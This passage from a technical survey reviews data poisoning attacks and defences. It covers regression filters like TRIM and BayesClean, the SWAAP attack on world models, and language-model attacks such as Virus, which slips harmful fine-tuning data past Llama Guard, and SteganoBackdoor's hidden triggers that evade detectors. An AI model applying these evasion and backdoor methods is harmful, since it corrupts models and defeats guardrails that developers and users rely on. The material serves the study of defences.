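Huber regression did poorly at all three settings on every dataset except Appliances. Most defences also failed to protect the neural networks against stealthy attacks, and on the loan data the defences' gains were generally smaller for the neural networks than for the linear model.

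A negative gain can mean that the poisons escaped, but it can also mean that the defence caught them and discarded too much clean data. The settings made the second explanation likely. Because TRIM and SEVER need a quota and the poison fraction went up to 45%, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set such defences to reject 40% of the examples at every poison fraction. With 7.5% poisons, even a perfect filter with that quota would discard 35% of the clean data. At α = 0.1 the poisons do little harm, so the lost data could easily outweigh any benefit of removing them.

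*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) had already found this weakness by giving TRIM estimates of the poison fraction from 0% to 10%. Test error rose when the estimate was too low, because poisons remained, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed clean examples that carried useful information. Defence gain combines these two causes in the 2026 experiments, whereas true and false positive rates for each filter would separate them.

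But the quota explains only part of this result. In one of the paper's synthetic examples, the attacker only limited how extreme the poisons could be, and TRIM rejected several clean points and none of the poisons. The filtered model was further from the clean model than the unfiltered one was. This suggests that a simple limit on the poisons' values can sometimes replace R, but the experiments on real data do not compare the two.

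### How TRIM can amplify an attack

A regression that predicts the same number for every example is enough to show the mechanism. Clean labels follow N(0,1), so σ = 1, and the model predicts the average label. Suppose poisons make up 30% of the total and all have the label δ. The table gives the error in the final prediction, calculated for a very large dataset. The last column relates to BayesClean, the defence described below.

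| Poison label δ | No defence | TRIM, rejecting 40% | BayesClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.17 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

At δ = 5, TRIM rejects every poison and recovers the right answer, but at δ = 1 it nearly triples the error. The poisons first pull the average to 0.3, which puts them closer to it than most clean examples are. TRIM then discards clean examples, mainly those below the average, so each round moves the average closer to the poisons. Even a defender who knew the correct quota and rejected exactly 30% would end up at 0.72. SEVER's score in this example is the squared residual, so it ranks the examples as TRIM does.

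Carnerero Cano calls the point at which this assumption breaks down a model's *poisonability*: the number of poisons at which clean examples and poisons have the same average error under the poisoned model. In the example above, with p for the poison fraction of the total, clean examples have an average squared error of 1 + p²δ² and poisons have (1 − p)²δ². The two are equal when

p = (1 − 1/δ²)/2.

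The breaking point is 37.5% for δ = 2 and 28% for δ = 1.5. For δ = 1 it is zero, so even a single poison has a smaller squared error than the average clean example. A poisoning rate of 30% is above the breaking point for δ = 1.5 but below it for δ = 2, which fits TRIM's sudden change from failure to success in the table.

### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' own defence, *BayesClean*, needs neither a quota nor a trusted set. The defender fits a Bayesian linear regression to all the data, which gives a mean prediction for each example and a *predictive variance*, a measure of how far the label might reasonably fall from it:

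predictive variance = estimated noise + uncertainty about the weights.

BayesClean estimates the noise level from the data. If poisoned examples do not fit the same line as clean ones, the leftover error grows and the noise estimate rises. This widens the range of acceptable labels, so the defender keeps more clean examples than with a fixed cutoff.

The defence accepts examples within 0.5 predictive standard deviations of the mean prediction, marks those between 0.5 and 1.5 for inspection, and rejects the rest. In the experiments, the defender also rejected the examples marked for inspection, so the effective cutoff was 0.5.

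The acceptance rule needs correcting before anyone implements it. As printed, it accepts a label y if

|y| ≤ |μ + 0.5s|,

where μ is the mean prediction and s is the predictive standard deviation. If μ is −3 and s is 1, this would reject a label of exactly −3 and accept a label of 0. The paper's description and plots show a band around the prediction, so the intended rule is almost certainly |y − μ| ≤ 0.5s.

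BayesClean avoids estimating the number of poisons, but on clean data with normal residuals, the fixed cutoffs of that band would discard about 62% of the examples, more than the 40% that the other defences discarded. The band is also narrow enough to exclude poisons at one standard deviation, where R draws them.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared BayesClean with TRIM, SEVER, Proda and DUTI. Proda, a successor to TRIM, starts from enough small random groups of examples that at least one is almost certainly free of poisons. The researchers used groups of five to limit the computation, although five examples can't determine a linear model with 88 features. DUTI ("debugging using trusted items") identifies training examples that conflict with a trusted set, which in this comparison was about 3% of the size of the training set.

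TRIM, SEVER and Proda mostly did well at low poison fractions and badly at high ones. BayesClean's gain was steadier and sometimes rose with the poison fraction. It was competitive against aggressive attacks at low fractions, and beat most of the other defences once poisons exceeded roughly 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attacker took the risk of detection into account. DUTI also did well except on Boston Housing, where it had only eight trusted houses for checking a model with 13 features. In a separate synthetic test, TRIM began to miss some poisons at about 24% even though it was given their exact number, while BayesClean still filtered them at 30%.

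The same linear BayesClean model also helped to screen data for neural networks, mainly against stealthy attacks with many poisoned samples. In some cases, though, a defender would have done better with no filter than with BayesClean.

The constant-prediction example suggests why BayesClean's results are steady but not uniformly good. At δ = 1 it rejects every poison, yet the error falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. The poisons have already moved the centre of the band, so the clean examples that survive are near the wrong value. BayesClean filters only once, so it cannot correct this, but it also avoids the repeated drift that raises TRIM's error to 0.84. Against distant poisons at δ = 5, filtering only once is a disadvantage, and TRIM does much better.

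The example also contradicts part of the rationale for BayesClean. Poisons increase the variance of the labels only if δ² exceeds 1/(1 − p), which at 30% poisoning requires δ above about 1.2. At δ = 1 the variance falls to 0.91, because the poisons are packed more tightly than the clean labels. BayesClean still rejects the poisons, but it does so because its band is narrow rather than because its uncertainty has increased.

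BayesClean's advantage is therefore mostly at poison fractions that other researchers consider extreme. Jagielski and colleagues note that studies rarely consider more than 20%, because attackers usually control only a small part of the data and because an accurate regression function may be impossible to learn above that level. Higher fractions are plausible in some industrial systems, given Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' argument about compromised sensors. For a dataset with many independent contributors, the results below 15% or 20% matter more, and they give weaker support for choosing BayesClean over TRIM with a sensible quota.

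### An attacker who knows about BayesClean

The attacks in these experiments did not take BayesClean into account, but BayesClean's designers knew how the attack worked. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published attack optimized against BayesClean.

The obvious first change to the attack is to replace σ in the risk function with a smaller distance. In the constant-prediction example with 30% poisons, a label of 0.63 is just inside BayesClean's band. Without a defence, poisons with this label shift the prediction by 0.19. BayesClean keeps all of them but discards about two thirds of the clean examples, which increases the shift to 0.43, compared with the 0.28 it leaves when the poisons are at one standard deviation. This small change to the attack therefore turns BayesClean from slightly helpful to harmful. The result could differ for real regression models, which have many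 features, but an attacker with this much knowledge of the data could easily try the change.

An attacker could also target the Bayesian model itself. In *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025), Carreau and colleagues attacked Bayesian linear regression by removing some real examples and duplicating others. Altering 10% of the data moved the model's *posterior*, its distribution of plausible parameter values, significantly towards the attacker's target, and altering 30% made the posterior roughly match that target.

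That attack required the attacker to specify the entire target distribution. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) removed this requirement, so the attacker can target a few chosen averages, such as the mean of one regression coefficient. The method gives every example a weight, where 0 deletes it, 1 keeps it, and higher whole numbers add copies. The attacker measures how the log-likelihood of each example varies with the chosen quantity across samples from the posterior, then lowers the weights of examples that support high values if the quantity is too high, or raises them if it is too low. The attacker knows the data, the prior and the likelihood. To reduce the risk of detection, the attacker limits the total number of changes and the number of copies of any one example.

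Naveiro and colleagues do not attack BayesClean, which also estimates its noise level differently from a full Bayesian analysis. But BayesClean centers its band on the mean prediction of a posterior fitted to untrusted data, and their method is designed to shift this kind of quantity. Copies of real examples also have ordinary features and labels, so a filter based on each example's residual is unlikely to reject them.

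## Poisoned data for world models and language models, 2026

A *world model* estimates the next state of an environment from its current state and an action, so an agent can compare plans before acting. TD-MPC2, the agent in most of the experiments below, compares 512 possible sequences of actions over the next three steps, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. If the world model is wrong about where an action leads, the agent can choose badly even when its planning method works as intended.

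Developers may pretrain a world model on a large dataset and then fine-tune it on experience collected by the robot or simulator that will use it. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* that an attacker can reach the fine-tuning data more easily than the pretraining data, for example through compromised logging software. They call their attack SWAAP.

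Each record in the fine-tuning data is a *transition*, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. SWAAP changes only the next state, and only in a limited share of transitions. The world model learns by minimizing its squared error on the next state, so changing the next state is equivalent to changing a label in a regression, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' attack does. But the attacker aims to lower the agent's *return*, the total reward it collects in an episode. A small prediction error can lower the return a lot if it changes which action looks best.

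### A harmful model first, then the data

Optimizing the poisons directly would require working out how each change to the data affects the model, then the agent's plans, and finally its return. SWAAP instead splits this bilevel problem into two stages.

The first stage searches for a harmful world model that stays close to the true dynamics. It minimizes

return in the real environment when planning with the model + λ × the model's prediction error.

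The attacker saves versions of the model during the search and picks one with both a low return and a low error.

In the second stage, the attacker alters transitions so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. This uses gradient matching, the technique behind Souri and colleagues' image poisons. The attacker selects the transitions that fit the harmful model worst and adjusts their next states to minimize

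(1 − α) × (1 − cos(g, g\*)) + α × sum of (d − e)² over the altered transitions.

Here g is the gradient produced by the poisoned data, and g\* is the gradient that would move the clean model towards the harmful one. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction. For each altered transition, d is the distance between the altered next state and the recorded one, and e is the clean model's ordinary prediction error. The stealth weight is α.

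SWAAP's penalty is zero when d, the altered state's distance from the recorded state, equals e, the clean model's prediction error, so it favors changes of about that size. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' residual-based penalty similarly pulls poisoned points to one standard deviation from the regression line. A filter, however, would measure the altered state's distance from the model's prediction. When d equals e, that distance can be anywhere from 0 to 2e, depending on the direction of the change, so the penalty limits the residual without fixing it at its normal value.

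In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, pretrained weights and training loss. The first stage took one to two hours on a single consumer graphics card, and the second about ten minutes.

### How much reward the agents lost

Hu and colleagues pretrained each world model on a million clean transitions and fine-tuned it on 5,000, of which SWAAP altered 10%. The table gives average returns over ten independent runs. "Random target" is the same attack, but it uses random changes to the true next states in place of the harmful model. "Model replaced" means the attacker installs the harmful model directly, which requires far more access. The stealth weight was 0.9, except on Humanoid-Walk and Lift-Cube, where it was 0.99.

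| Task | Clean | Random target | SWAAP | Model replaced | Return lost to SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-Walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 | 11% |
| Humanoid-Run | 584 | 567 | 515 | 189 | 12% |
| Dog-Walk | 798 | 794 | 748 | 523 | 6% |
| Dog-Run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 | 25% |
| Cheetah-Run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 | 4% |
| Pen-Twirl-Hard | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 | 22% |
| Reach-Hard | 743 | 664 | 606 | 410 | 18% |
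| MW-Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 | 8% |
| MW-Soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 | 14% |
| Lift-Cube | 193 | 178 | 175 | 136 | 9% |
| Pick-Cube | 161 | 158 | 147 | 117 | 9% |
| Stack-Cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 | 17% |

At these stealthy settings, the losses range from 4% to 25%. SWAAP did more damage than the random target on ten of the twelve tasks, which suggests that searching for a harmful model usually helps. On MW-Push, a task in which a robot arm pushes an object, the random target reduced the agent's return by 17% and SWAAP reduced it by only 8%, although the average deviation in the data was almost the same. Replacing the model with the harmful one usually did much more damage than either attack, because a few hundred altered transitions can only partly reproduce the harmful model.

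The share of all fine-tuning transitions that were poisoned made a large difference on Humanoid-Walk, a task in which a simulated human body has to walk. These results use α = 0.9.

| Poison fraction | Return | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 866 | – |
| 1% | 844 | 3% |
| 5% | 739 | 15% |
| 10% | 521 | 40% |
| 20% | 317 | 63% |
| 30% | 242 | 72% |

The return of 521 at 10% is much lower than the 775 in the main results. The stealth weight was lower (0.9 instead of 0.99), but the experiments also measure variation differently. The standard deviation of 332 is across individual episodes rather than independent runs, and its size suggests that the agent walked almost normally in some episodes and failed early in others. The figures in this table are therefore less certain than the main results.

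More clean data weakened the attack but did not stop it. With 500 altered transitions, the agent's return rose from 521 to 679 as the fine-tuning set grew from 5,000 to 25,000 transitions. In the largest set, the altered transitions made up only 2% of the data, but the agent lost 22% of its return.

### Screening trajectories with CUSUM

*CUSUM*, short for "cumulative sum", looks for a series of small anomalies that would each pass unnoticed. Hu and colleagues apply it to *trajectories*, which are sequences of consecutive transitions. At each step t, the defender computes the residual x, the distance between the recorded next state and a clean reference model's prediction, and updates a running total:

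S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − κ).

Here m is the median residual on clean trajectories and κ is an allowance for normal variation. Residuals above m + κ raise the total, and smaller ones lower it, but never below zero. A trajectory's suspicion score is its highest total. The defender sets the threshold on held-out clean trajectories, aiming to flag 5% of them.

The table shows both detection and damage when 10% of transitions are altered. Hu and colleagues present the returns at α = 0.1 and 0.5 in bar charts without printed values. They report that a lower α generally reduces the agent's returns more.

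| Task | α | AUC | Poisoned trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MW-Push | 0.1 | 0.864 | 40% | 6% | plotted only |
| MW-Push | 0.5 | 0.550 | 8% | 6% | plotted only |
| MW-Push | 0.9 | 0.509 | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.1 | 0.665 | 20% | 10% | plotted only |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.5 | 0.530 | 10% | 10% | plotted only |
| Humanoid-Walk | 0.9 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% | 40% |
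| Humanoid-Walk | 0.99 | 0.520 | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On MW-Push, raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the detector's AUC from 0.864 to almost exactly chance. The attack at α = 0.9 still reduced the agent's return by 8%. Most of the drop in AUC had occurred by α = 0.5, so an attacker facing only this detector would have little reason to raise α further.

The evidence from Humanoid-Walk is weaker because the test compared only ten poisoned trajectories with ten clean ones. At α = 0.9, the detector flagged one poisoned trajectory and one clean one. With so few trajectories, an AUC can easily differ from its true value by 0.13, so even the drop from 0.665 to 0.520 could be due to chance. The MW-Push test used 50 poisoned and 50 clean trajectories, enough to show that the attack at α = 0.1 was detectable.

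CUSUM is also poor at detecting scattered poisoned transitions. Suppose the allowance κ is 0.05. Ten consecutive residuals that exceed the median by 0.10 raise the total to 0.5, but if ordinary transitions separate them, each small rise disappears before the next. SWAAP alters one transition in ten, so the total builds up only if the altered transitions are close together or their residuals are very large.

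### What the other defences measured

TRIM made the attack more damaging. It discarded the 20% of transitions with the largest residuals, and the return on Humanoid-Walk fell from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM removed clean transitions and kept the poisons, as it did in the regression example with poisons at one standard deviation. Even if every discarded transition was clean, the poison fraction would have risen only from 10% to 12.5%. That increase alone would not explain the drop, since the return was still 317 with 20% poison and no TRIM. The discarded clean transitions may have been especially useful for correcting the model, but the returns also varied widely between episodes.

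None of these defences was designed for SWAAP. The residual filter, CUSUM and TRIM all detect unusually large prediction errors, which the penalty is meant to avoid. They are therefore held-out detectors only in a narrow sense, as in the regression experiments.

A simpler check would expose the standard version of the attack. A recorded trajectory stores each intermediate state twice, as the next state of one transition and the starting state of the following one. SWAAP changes only the first copy, so a defender who has kept the transitions in order can find the poisons by looking for mismatches. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a version that changes both copies. With 5% of transitions selected for poisoning, the return on Humanoid-Walk was 784, about 10% below normal. But the average relative deviation in the data was 0.102, compared with 0.090 for clean data in the main experiment. Each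 poison now alters two transitions, so at most 10% of them were affected. If the clean data were comparable, the deviation of the affected transitions must have more than doubled on average, which would make them easier to detect.

The fine-tuned model's prediction errors can also reveal the attack. On MW-Push, its relative prediction error during use rose from 0.080 to 0.171, although the poisoned dataset's average deviation had barely changed. A defender could notice this by comparing predictions with actual outcomes, but only after the agent has started acting on the poisoned model.

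The attack also had some effect on a model the attacker could not inspect. Hu and colleagues generated poisoned data with a world model trained only on MW-Soccer, then used it to fine-tune a multi-task model. With α = 0.1, the return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on MW-Soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on MW-Push. The standard deviations ranged from 382 to 692, so this is only preliminary evidence of transfer.

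### Detection terms in poisoned text

Evading detection is a different problem in text, because replacing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical or change its meaning. An early approach, *AdvBDGen* (2024), trained a generator of backdoor triggers against two discriminators. The generator had to make triggers that the stronger discriminator could recognize but the weaker one could not. A backdoor trigger cannot be completely undetectable, because the victim's model has to learn to recognize it. pGAN has only one discriminator, which its generator is trained to fool.

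In *Virus*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off for attacks on fine-tuning services, where customers upload training data and a guardrail model screens it for harmful content. Their objective weights passing the guardrail by λ and preserving the text's harmful effect on training by 1 − λ. In the table, 10% of the 500 uploaded examples were harmful. Damage is the share of harmful test questions that the fine-tuned model answered harmfully.

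| Stealth weight λ | Poisons that passed the filter | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 14.0% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 21.9% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 30.4% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 14.1% |

The attack did the most damage at an intermediate stealth weight. At λ = 0.1, it passed the filter completely, and its rate of harmful answers was only about four percentage points below the 35.3% that the unoptimized poisons produced without filtering. At λ = 1, nothing in the objective preserved the harmful effect, but some of it remained because the optimization had started from harmful text.

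Huang and colleagues optimized their poisons against Llama Guard 2 and used the same model as the filter in their main tests, so these results show how well the poisons evade a known filter, not one held out from the optimization. In the example they print, the optimization also replaced some words with meaningless strings, which a person or a fluency filter might notice.

*Perplexity*, the usual automated measure of fluency, is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025), in *SteganoBackdoor*, penalize high perplexity when making poisons for text classifiers. Their backdoor responds to an ordinary name or phrase, such as "James Bond", which never appears in the finished poisons. The attack's objective is

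payload loss + λ_f × fluency penalty + λ_o × overlap penalty.

The payload loss is low when training on the poison strengthens the backdoor. The overlap penalty discourages words that the model represents similarly to the trigger. Both penalties stay close to zero below a threshold taken from clean data and rise steeply above it, so they behave almost like hard constraints.

With 50 poisons among 67,349 movie-review sentences, the "James Bond" backdoor worked on 93.5% of triggered test inputs, compared with 97.3% for an ordinary attack that left the trigger in the poisons. After five detectors had screened the data, the "James Bond" backdoor still worked on 88.1%, while the ordinary attack fell to 14.6%.

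Xue and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The vocabulary restriction limits replacements to dictionary words that don't resemble the trigger.

| Used alongside the payload loss | Backdoor success after filtering | Poisons left, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency penalty | 14.6% | 3 |
| Overlap penalty | 34.5% | 13 |
| Both penalties | 56.8% | 23 |
| Overlap penalty and vocabulary restriction | 78.3% | 33 |
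| Both penalties and vocabulary restriction | 88.1% | 37 |

The fluency penalty was useless alone, since the other detectors still easily find a fluent sentence that contains the trigger. Once the trigger was gone, the penalty helped, but less than the vocabulary restriction, which is a hard constraint. The penalty targets one of the five detectors, ONION, which checks whether deleting a word makes a sentence much more fluent. The other four measure how predictions change under small edits or how strongly the model reacts to a sentence's words. Xue and colleagues did not use these four detectors' scores in the objective, so the four were held out.

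The attack still depends on knowing the victim's *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into the units a model processes. Poisons optimized with RoBERTa's tokenizer succeeded 93.5% of the time on RoBERTa but only 5.5% on BERT, which splits text differently. A defender who screens data with a model that has a different tokenizer may miss these poisons, but training with a tokenizer the attacker did not expect largely defeats the attack.

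### Does evasion need a detection term?

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that a language-model poisoning attack survived 11 defences that operate on the training data, although some audits of the trained model detected a simpler version of the attack. The attack evaded those defences without optimizing its poisons against a detection penalty, so defenders can't assume that poisons will look strange just because the attacker didn't work to disguise them.

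A detection penalty matters most when optimizing a poison for damage produces unnatural text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) optimized poisons for language-model pretraining without a stealth requirement, and a standard quality classifier rated every one as low quality. *Confundo* (2026), which generates misleading documents for systems that look up text before answering, needed an explicit reward for fluency to produce natural text. These documents poison a search database rather than training data, but optimizing them raises the same problem.

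Other attacks start with fluent text, so they have less to correct. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), deliberately biased generated responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for benign responses in the same training set. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore discard more benign responses than biased ones.

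Adapting an attack to a known detector does not always work. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters pairs of images and captions by checking how the two relate to other examples and whether phrases recur. Attackers who knew how it worked spread two, four or eight alternative wordings across their poisons. These attacks still succeeded more than 86% of the time without a defence, but TraceGuard found every poison.
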